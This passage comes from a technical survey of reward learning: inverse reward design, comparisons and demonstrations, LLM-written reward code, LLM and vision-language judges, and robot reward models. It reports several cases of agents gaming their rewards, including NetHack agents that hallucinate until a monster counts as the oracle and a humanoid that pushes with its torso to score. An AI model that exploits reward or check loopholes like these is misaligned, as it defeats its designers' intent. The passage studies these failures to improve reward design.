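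These results depend on the true reward being among the candidates and on the designer making random errors. The team notes that real designers may make systematic errors, and leaves tests with people for later work.

### Asking the designer

A finished reward mostly shows which behavior the designer considers best. In the courier's original garden, a reward that produces the path suggests that the bed penalty is above 2, but doesn't show whether it is above 6. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking the designer to choose between rewards that both produce suboptimal behavior. For example, "−1 per step" sends the courier along the short route and "+1 per step" sends it on the detour. A designer who picks the second reward indicates that the bed penalty is above 6.

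The method selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | r) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The best question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the true reward. A variant asks the designer to set one or a few weights while the program fixes the others.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights and on navigating a grid, with 20 questions per run. After as few as five questions, small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to better choices in new environments than the full set of 10,000. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results further. But the designer was simulated and made errors exactly as the method assumed, with the same β. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. If the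 garden has no beds, for example, someone has to add one before any question can reveal the bed penalty.

Designers can also provide more information by writing a separate reward for each environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat each of these rewards as separate evidence about the intended reward and multiply the likelihoods. In tests with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

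The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When all five were present, the two methods performed about equally, because the designer had to weigh every feature at once with either method. Participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so the study measured only how well people set weights when they already know what they want.

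### Demonstrations and comparisons on Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons without computing a distribution over rewards. Their agent first imitated an expert's play, then learned from comparisons of short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. Either people or a program judged the clips. In some runs, the team added comparisons automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and labeling the expert's as better.

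Combining demonstrations and comparisons outperformed imitation in eight of nine games when the comparisons came from a program with access to the game's score. Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely finds any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations did better than 6,800 comparisons without them. Demonstrations made little difference in most other games and hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly.

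Comparisons made by people led to better results than those made by the program in only one game, Beamrider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The reward model then gave high scores for heading that way, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless moves.

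### Correcting a written reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from an existing reward r₀ and use comparisons to learn a correction:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The starting reward, r₀, can be a rough formula, code written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. For the courier, r₀ could be −1 per step, and the correction would learn the bed penalty. In one button-pressing test, Cao and colleagues took a reward network trained on demonstrations and continued training it on comparisons, which gave only 20% success. Success rose to 100% when they instead kept the network fixed and added a correction. They attribute the difference to the sudden change of training objective, which can destabilize a network.

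A good starting reward also made training less sensitive to wrong answers. The table shows success rates on the button task when a program gave the wrong answer to some of the comparisons.

| Starting reward | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (an existing comparison method) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Rough formula | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

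The team also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and moving it to a goal, the method with a starting reward succeeded 95% of the time, while the method without one never succeeded. A program, rather than people, supplied the preference comparisons for these experiments. In a separate simulated task, five volunteers answered 400 questions, and the starting reward again sped up learning. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so they were not judging by eye alone.

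Residual models and inverse reward design treat the written reward differently. In the formal version of a residual model, a regularization term pulls the correction to the written reward toward zero unless comparisons support it. If nobody has compared clips showing flower beds, the learned reward still gives the courier no penalty for crossing them, whereas inverse reward design would leave that penalty uncertain. The residual method is much easier to run with neural networks, but its safety in new places depends on people having compared clips that show the hazards found there.

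### Which feedback is worth the effort

A fair comparison of feedback types would give each the same amount of a person's time. Ibarz and colleagues come closest to this, reporting that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Other studies compare types of feedback using the same number of answers. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner in grid worlds ask for ten demonstrations, ten comparisons or a mixture. Demonstrations were more informative at first, when almost any reward was still possible, and comparisons were better later for telling similar rewards apart. The mixture did better than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

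Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on ten simulated robot and driving tasks in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They generated 10,000 examples of each of six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups. The two types based on groups generally produced the best policies, but demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice, had no general advantage.

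Collecting equal numbers of demonstrations, comparisons and descriptions takes different amounts of effort. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours. Recording 10,000 expert demonstrations of up to 50 steps would probably take much longer, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from people. The ranking therefore shows how informative perfect examples of each type are, but not which type is the best use of a limited budget. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites evidence that comparisons are more informative when people say how much better one option is, rather than only which is better.

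Mixing all six types did not reliably help. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single type on one running task, but did no better than the average type on a walking task. Averaging may partly explain this, since it gives a poor reward model the same influence as a good one, but weighting the models by their confidence did not fix this.

### One noise model for every kind of feedback

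The main objection to reward-rational choice is that people make different kinds of mistakes in different tasks. A person giving a demonstration may slip on the joystick, a rater may give everything a 7, and someone may reach for the off button in a panic. A model that gives all these errors the same form will give too much weight to some feedback and too little to the rest.

A partial solution is to give each type of feedback its own β. Suppose the courier robot's owner prefers the path in a comparison, but slips while demonstrating and steers the robot along the short route. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both, it assigns a 5% probability to a bed penalty of 6. Lowering β to 0.2 for the demonstration alone raises that probability to 42%. Ghosal and colleagues' user study, which used deliberately slippery controls, suggests that researchers can measure such differences.

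A separate β changes how many mistakes the model expects, but not what kind. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, go further and give each type its own formula. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and demonstrations are Boltzmann-rational at each step. For ratings, the model learns where a person draws the line between, say, a 3 and a 4, and these lines need not be evenly spaced. For stops, the chance that the person steps in at time t, if they have not done so already, is

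h(t) = 1 − exp( −λ Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ Δₖ ), summed over the steps k up to t

where Δₖ is how much worse the action at step k was than the best one, λ is how unforgiving the person is, and ρ is how well they remember earlier mistakes. Driving into the flower bed costs the courier's owner 3 points compared with taking the path. An owner with λ = 0.5 would stop the robot right after that step with probability 78%, and one with λ = 0.1 with probability 26%.

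The two models of when the owner stops the robot can disagree. Once the courier is in the flower bed, the damage is done and the door is one step away. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the owner compares what happens next with and without the stop, so pressing the button would be a mistake. In Baur and colleagues' model, the owner is reacting to what the robot has already done. Testing which model is right requires feedback from real people. Baur and colleagues report that learning from all four types of feedback together gave better results than learning from any one, but their feedback was simulated.

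Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that mistakes in different types of feedback are independent. An owner who doesn't know about the path will leave it out of both the demonstrations and the written reward, and the robot will count this one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence, even with a better β for each type.

Independence can also fail because people choose which kind of feedback to give. If the owner could have nudged the robot onto another route but switched it off instead, that suggests no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues model the person as first choosing a type of feedback, then choosing specific feedback of that type. In a simulated grid with lava, a robot that took the choice of type into account learned more from the same feedback. But when the simulated person chose the type at random, assuming the choice was deliberate made the robot's decisions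 worse, so Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping that assumption for people who show little sign of choosing deliberately.

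## Language models as a source of reward

The courier's owner could state the whole task in one sentence, such as "deliver quickly, but keep off the flowers." A language model can help turn that sentence into a reward because it has learned from a lot of text about parcels, gardens and what people object to. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes models that write the code of a reward function from models that supply reward values. These values can come from scores, comparisons or written criteria.

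| Model's output | Example for the courier | Calls to the model | What the agent trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A function that subtracts 1 per step and 5 per flower bed | One, or one for each version of the code | The function's output at every step |
| Score | "Yes" when asked whether a trip spared the flowers | One per trip, unless a program stores the answers | 1 or 0 for the trip |
| Comparison | "Parcel delivered" is better than "tulip crushed" | One per labeled pair | The output of a reward model fitted to the labels |
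| Rubric grade | 0.7 for sparing the flowers, 0.3 for arriving within 4 steps | At least one per attempt | The total grade |

### Reward code written from a description

Reward code suits simulators, where a program can look up the position of every object. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write this code from a sentence describing the goal, an outline of the environment in Python and a list of useful functions. In some runs, the prompt also included the reward code for a similar task. A program ran GPT-4's code and returned any error messages for repair, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. The agent then trained on the code's output without any more calls to GPT-4.

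Policies trained on GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or outperformed those trained on expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. The team had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert rewards, so the comparison did not favor GPT-4. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real robot arm.

A short instruction can leave out something important. For example, GPT-4 wrote a reward to make a four-legged robot lie down, but the robot ended up upside down. Xie and colleagues let a user watch a video of the result and comment in plain language, and GPT-4 then rewrote the code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments, written by the researchers themselves, raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. The comments helped less when the first version of the code was poor.

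### Revising the code after training

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revision as well:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment's source code, without its reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy on each one that runs, and measures the policy with a fixed task score, such as the success rate.
3. The program takes the best reward function and lists how the task score and each component of the reward changed during training.
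4. GPT-4 uses this list to write 16 revised versions, and the loop repeats.

For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each. This produced 400 reward functions per task, and each one that executed needed its own training run.

The component values help show which part of the reward to change, which a low task score alone would not. Suppose the courier robot's first reward subtracts 1 per step and 1.5 for each flower bed crossed. If the bed component is still −1.5 per trip after training, the robot must be crossing the bed every time, and GPT-4 can increase the penalty. Without the component values, Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% on nine of the benchmark tasks.

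Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. Some of its best rewards correlated negatively with the experts' rewards. Revision helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts. However, Eureka selected its rewards with the same task score used in the final comparison, while each expert reward was a single finished version. The result shows that the loop is good at finding a reward that raises a given score, which a person still has to supply.

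A robot can also achieve a high score in an unwanted way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added video to the loop to catch such cases. The system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward component for each. After training, GPT-5 examines videos of the policy, grades each subtask and explains the grade, then revises the subtasks and the code. The team reran Eureka with GPT-5 and the same computing budget. In the table, "alignment" is how well the videos match the instruction, rated from 0 to 1.

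| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The two systems differed most on the longer humanoid tasks. One of these was to walk up behind a package and push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package. An early RDA policy leaned on it with its torso, which always succeeded but had an alignment of only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact in the video and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

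GPT-4.1 gave the alignment ratings, so they may have some of the same errors as the GPT-5 grades that guided the search. The success rates do not have this problem, and RDA had no advantage in success rate on the humanoid tasks. RDA also has trouble when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

### Scoring each attempt

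A language model can also judge the agent's behavior directly. According to *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use a large language model for reward design. The prompt to GPT-3 contained a description of the task, the user's goal, a text account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether this met the goal. A program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

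The team tested this on three tasks. In the ultimatum game, the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money. In the matrix games, two players each choose an action, and the goal is an outcome with a property such as equal payoffs. In the negotiation task, the agent bargains over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as "stubborn". The baseline was a classifier trained on the few examples in the prompt, except in the matrix games, where it was GPT-3 without the description of the goal.

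| Task | Correct rewards, baseline | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, baseline | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agent could be more accurate than its rewards because it had to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to identify all of them. In the negotiation task, the classifier needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3, which had three examples with short explanations. In a pilot study, ten people chose a negotiating style and explained three examples of it. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for following that style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the opposite labels.

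A yes-or-no score gives the agent little to learn from. If the courier robot is scored only on whether it spared the flowers, the path and the detour both earn 1, and it has no reason to take the shorter one. The number of calls to the language model is another limit. Kwon and colleagues could reuse GPT-3's saved answers for the two simpler tasks, but a long game produces too many different situations for that. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for 2 billion steps. In the 19 to 20 hours this took, a small language model on one graphics processor labeled about 810,000 game messages. At that rate, labeling all 2 billion steps would take more than five years.

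### Comparing pairs of events

Comparisons require fewer calls to the language model because, as in RLHF, only the reward model's training pairs need labels. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) applied this approach to NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game and describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens."

The team first collected about 10 million observations from agents trained on the game's score. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then received 500,000 pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. A small network fitted these choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The agent's reward for a message m was

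r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where r(m) is the network's score, N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game and ε is a threshold that removes low, noisy scores. With β = 3, the second appearance of a message is worth an eighth of the first, so the agent cannot collect much reward by repeating one event.

Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score rewards agents for going deeper, so agents trained on it hurried down into levels they could not survive. Agents trained on Llama 2's choices stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. Many of the highest-rated messages also described events that tend to lead to progress, such as a door opening, so the agent received a reward well before any gain in score.

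In a harder task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then stand peacefully near another monster until it looked like the oracle, which the game's check counted as success. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick, probably because they lacked the survival skills that the other agents had learned from Llama 2's choices. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that work well separately produce bad behavior together.

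The reward also depends on what the messages mention. If the courier's log contained only "Parcel delivered after 2 steps" and "Parcel delivered after 4 steps", any competent language model would choose the first, and the robot would learn to drive through the flowers.

Collecting a varied set of messages in advance requires an agent that already plays reasonably well, and Motif's data came from agents trained on the game's score. ONI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, avoids this requirement by labeling the agent's own experience during training. It sends the newest unlabeled messages to the language model while the agent keeps playing. It can store the labels in a lookup table, train a classifier on them or fit a reward model to comparisons. ONI matched Motif's performance although the language model labeled at most about 0.04% of the observations.

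### AI feedback for language models

The same approach can train language models, with a model replacing the contractors who compare answers in RLHF. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used written principles to guide these comparisons and make a model less harmful. The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Labeling each pair of answers takes one model call, and the rest of the training works as in RLHF.

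Written principles are easier to inspect and change than the habits of 40 contractors. But the policy learns from the labeling model's choices, which may not follow the principles. For instance, if the labeling model tends to pick longer answers, the reward model will learn to reward length even if length isn't in the principles.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric replaces the overall choice with a list of criteria for a particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each criterion j has a weight wⱼ and a check cⱼ. If the weights add up to 1, the reward for answer y to prompt x can be written as

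r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y)

A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as a match with the known answer. Other rubrics have several. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric gives 0.5 for advising cool running water, 0.3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 0.2 for plain language. A plainly written answer that advises cool running water but doesn't explain when to see a doctor earns 0.7. A comparison could show that another answer was better, but not which part was missing.

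A rubric still needs the right weights. The rubric in the first table gives the courier's path 1, the detour 0.7 and the short route 0.3. It ranks the detour above the short route, although the owner's true reward does not, so if someone fences off the path, the robot will take the detour. A rubric can also omit something important, so an answer that meets every criterion but adds one dangerous piece of advice may get full marks. If a language model applies the criteria, its mistakes also become errors in the reward.

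Rubrics can help even when an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either signal alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) focuses on tasks with no automatic check, where judging an answer may be easier than writing a good one.

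### A comparison of four methods in 2024

Most of these studies tested one method on tasks that suited it. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four methods on the same tasks:

- AI feedback: the model compares two observations, and a reward model learns from its choices.
- Direct scores: the model rates an observation, typically from 0 to 5.
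- Reward code: the model writes a function of variables such as positions.
- Embeddings: a program converts the observation and a description of the goal into lists of numbers and rewards the agent for their similarity.

The tasks came from four domains: MiniWob-Hard, a set of five difficult web tasks such as completing a form field; the word-guessing game Wordle; NetHack; and three MetaWorld tasks for a simulated robot arm. The judgments came from open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. The agents never received the environment's own reward. Each result is an average over ten runs.

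AI feedback was the only method that produced useful rewards in every domain. Direct scores did nearly as well in MiniWob-Hard but much worse in NetHack. Embeddings performed worst overall. Results for reward code depended on the model and the information it received, as this further test on MetaWorld shows.

| Method | Model | Information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-4o | Images | 0% |
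| Code | GPT-4o | Images and an expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code | Llama 3 70B | State variables and background knowledge | 10% |
| Code | GPT-4o | State variables | 5% |
| Code | GPT-4o | State variables and background knowledge | 76% |
| AI feedback | PaliGemma | Images | 72% |

The three highest scores are within the margin of error of one another, so with a strong model and expert help, code did as well as AI feedback. AI feedback had the advantage of needing only images and a small open model.

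That ranking describes the models of 2024. RDA's results suggest that reward code has since improved, because both RDA and Eureka beat expert-written rewards when they used GPT-5. But Lee and colleagues did not compare them with AI feedback or direct scores, so their results do not establish a new ranking. The older comparison also depended as much on the available information as on the models' ability. Even a better model cannot write code that penalizes crossing a flower bed if no variable records where the beds are.

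A simpler alternative to all four methods is to let the language model choose the actions. The 2024 study tested this with GPT-4o, using worked examples and several rounds of self-criticism. GPT-4o matched the agents trained with AI feedback in MiniWob-Hard but did much worse in the other three domains, even though the feedback came from less capable models. The agents had an advantage, however, because they could practice and GPT-4o could not. In a separate test, language models correctly predicted the next observation 65% of the time in MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model that judges NetHack messages doesn't need to make such predictions, because the agent learns from experience what its actions do.

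### Why the comparisons speed up learning

When a reward arrives only at the end of a task, the agent faces the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions helped earn it. Klissarov and colleagues studied this problem in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before. The reward model trained on AI feedback also gave high rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned the task in far fewer steps.

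The learned rewards resembled a value function, which gives the expected return from each state. They correlated more strongly with the value functions of well-trained agents than with those of less-trained agents. In Wordle, the correlation with the value function of a near-optimal policy was almost perfect. This fits the task given in the prompts, which was to choose the observation that showed more progress toward the goal.

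Such a function would be an ideal shaping potential, but these methods use the score itself as the reward, rather than the change in score, so the courier could keep collecting reward by waiting next to the door. Motif limits this by dividing the reward by N(m)^β.

The 2024 study found that the count in NetHack could be replaced by a prompt that had the model compare sequences of observations instead of single ones and included an instruction to avoid repetition. This worked only when labeling continued throughout training and the reward could depend on earlier observations. Performance collapsed when the labels were collected in advance.

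### Cheap labels and sensitive prompts

The main practical benefit is that language models save human labeling time. Christiano and colleagues found that people took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, a person would need 420 to 690 hours to label Motif's 500,000 pairs, and would have to know NetHack. Llama 2 already had some of this knowledge. It produced useful rewards even when the prompt contained no advice about the game, and one sentence of advice improved the results.

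The goal is also easy to change by adding instructions to the prompt. Agents collected 106% more gold with instructions favoring it than with the neutral prompt. Instructions favoring combat raised kills by 150%, while instructions favoring descent raised the number of levels descended by only 17%.

The same knowledge can mislead the model when a task differs from what it has learned. When the 2024 study changed the meaning of the colors in Wordle, the model's choices correlated very poorly with good play until the prompt included hints about the new rules. The effect was milder in Kwon and colleagues' matrix games, where rearranging which payoffs went with which actions made GPT-3 less accurate for most goals, possibly because it had learned the games in their usual form.

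More labels do not correct a consistent bias. Suppose a language model cares too much about speed and picks the courier's path over the short route only 40% of the time. With a step cost of 1 and β = 1, a reward model fitted to those choices sets the bed penalty at

c = 2 + ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.6

A million labels would make the estimate of c very precise, but the robot would still drive through the flowers, because it avoids them only if c is above 2. A single model may give the same wrong answer every time. Contractors also share some biases, but their disagreements can alert a researcher to a problem.

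Small changes to a prompt's wording can also change what agents learn. In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt but kept nearly the same meaning. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents' game scores barely changed, but in the oracle task, agents trained with the original prompt learned the hallucination trick, while those trained with the new one learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real oracle.

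## Vision-language models as judges of robot behavior

Vision-language models can judge a robot's behavior from images, so nobody has to describe the scene in words or supply the position of every object. A language model can't detect damage to the flower bed if the text log omits it, but a photo of the courier's route would show the crushed tulips. Researchers first used general-purpose models to judge robot behavior, then trained models specifically to score videos of robots.

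### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP is a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One produces embeddings of images and the other embeddings of sentences, and an image and a sentence that match get embeddings that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward, a method they call VLM-RM. Let g be the embedding of the goal sentence and s that of the current camera image, both scaled to length 1. The reward is

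R(s) = g · s

which is the cosine of the angle between them. For a simulated humanoid, the goal could be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Much of an image, such as the lighting, has nothing to do with the goal. The designer can therefore add a baseline prompt that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let b be its embedding, and let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward becomes

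R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ αp + (1 − α)s − g ‖²

This equals g · s when α = 0 and depends only on the position along the line from baseline to goal when α = 1. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, with b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0, 1, 0), and the third number measured glare.

| Image | Embedding | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, with glare | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Half kneeling, no glare | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | 0.87 | 0.90 |

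Without the baseline, the glare makes the kneeling robot score lower than the half-kneeling one. Values of α between 0 and 1 usually worked best, possibly because the line also leaves out something that matters.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid on eight poses without the baseline prompt. It succeeded every time on five of them, including kneeling and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. A single rater judged the results. Replacing the simulator's original colors with more natural ones raised success at kneeling from 36% to 91%. The humanoid never succeeded at kneeling when any of three smaller CLIP models supplied the reward, although the models' EPIC distance to human labels shrank steadily with size. A reward model can thus improve before the policy shows any benefit.

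### Comparing and rating images

CLIP's similarity scores are noisy and work poorly for tasks that involve handling objects. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses larger models, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, to compare pairs of camera images. One prompt asks the model to describe how well each image meets the goal. A second prompt includes that description and asks which image meets the goal better. The method discards pairs with no clear difference and fits a reward network to the rest with the Bradley–Terry model.

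RL-VLM-F beat rewards based on CLIP on all seven simulated tasks, which included opening a drawer and straightening a rope. On six tasks it did at least as well as training on comparisons computed from the benchmark's own reward. Asking the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well. In the drawer task most scores were 0, so the reward network learned to predict 0 for everything.

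The comparisons were more accurate when the two images showed clearly different amounts of progress. Their quality also depended on the model. Gemini-Pro did poorly on a cloth-folding task, so the team used GPT-4V instead.

A comparison also contains little information, and similar images produce many discarded pairs. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had Gemini rate one stretch of behavior at a time, for example as bad, average or good. In their method, ERL-VLM, the reward network's total for a stretch, rescaled to a number R̃ between 0 and 1, gives each rating i the probability

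P(i) ∝ exp( −(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁) )

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of that rating. With three equally wide ratings, a stretch at 0.9 has a 41% chance of "good", 35% of "average" and 24% of "bad".

Two changes made training more stable. Early in training almost every attempt is bad, so the program makes sure each batch contains every rating. The second change is the loss, 2(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the rating Gemini gave. This loss cannot exceed 2, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss has no limit, so one wrong rating does less harm.

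ERL-VLM beat the other methods on six of seven groups of simulated tasks. Its advantage over RL-VLM-F was largest in household tasks with only about 75 queries each. A real robot arm that learned from 50 demonstrations opened a drawer 60% of the time with ERL-VLM, compared with 37% with a reward given only on success and 23% with behavioral cloning. Four rating levels worked worse than two or three, probably because Gemini applied them less consistently.

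### Training evaluators on robot data

Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, which makes it hard to train a model to recognize failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful videos in two ways. They kept the video but changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot fails at "clean the pot". They also cut videos short. A vision-language model then checked the results. The team added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project where people score robots on many tasks. The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples, each graded from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete).

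The team trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL to predict the grade at the end of a run. On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter version's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

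Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

Grades are hard to assign when progress rises and falls during a failed run. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, get around this by combining three training objectives:

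L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The first term trains the model to pick the better of two videos, so a failed run doesn't need its own score if it is paired with a successful one. The second trains it to predict progress at each frame. For an expert's video of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the courier's four steps along the path would have targets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The third trains it to recognize when the task is complete. The training data include more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. The team also created examples of failure by pairing videos with the wrong instruction and by playing part of a video backward.

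Robometer was tested on how well it ranks failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Training on progress alone gave a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

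Robometer's rewards raised the success rate of π₀ on a real robot arm from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. Rewards from the smaller version of RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

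*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 35 million samples to compare a state before and after a change. The model outputs a "hop" between −1 and 1. A positive hop is the share of the remaining distance to the goal that the change covered, and a negative hop is the share of earlier progress that it undid. From 40% progress, a hop of 0.5 leads to 70%, and a hop of −0.5 then leads to 35%. The method uses these estimates to shape the reward in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Tan and colleagues report higher success rates in simulation and on real robots.

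### Five questions an evaluator can answer

The outputs of these systems are all called rewards, but they mean different things. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 methods into five families by what the output represents. The last column gives a possible output after the courier has taken two of the path's four steps.

| Family | Question | Output for the courier |
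|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 50% |
| Relative | Which is better? | Better than one step ago |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it in, and how well is it going? | Two steps left |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | 50%, not done, flowers intact |

RoboReward belongs to the outcome family and VLM-RM to absolute progress. RL-VLM-F and Robo-Dopamine are relative, and Robometer is a hybrid.

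Suppose the courier robot leaves the parcel at the door and the wind blows it one square away. An outcome score drops from 1 to 0. A progress score might drop to 0.75. If the robot is good at retrieving parcels, its chance of eventual success might still be 0.95. All three numbers can be correct, but a program that stops the robot whenever its "reward" falls below 0.5 would stop it only if it used the outcome score. The threshold would be meaningless for a score learned from comparisons, because adding 10 to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged.

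### A benchmark of real robot runs

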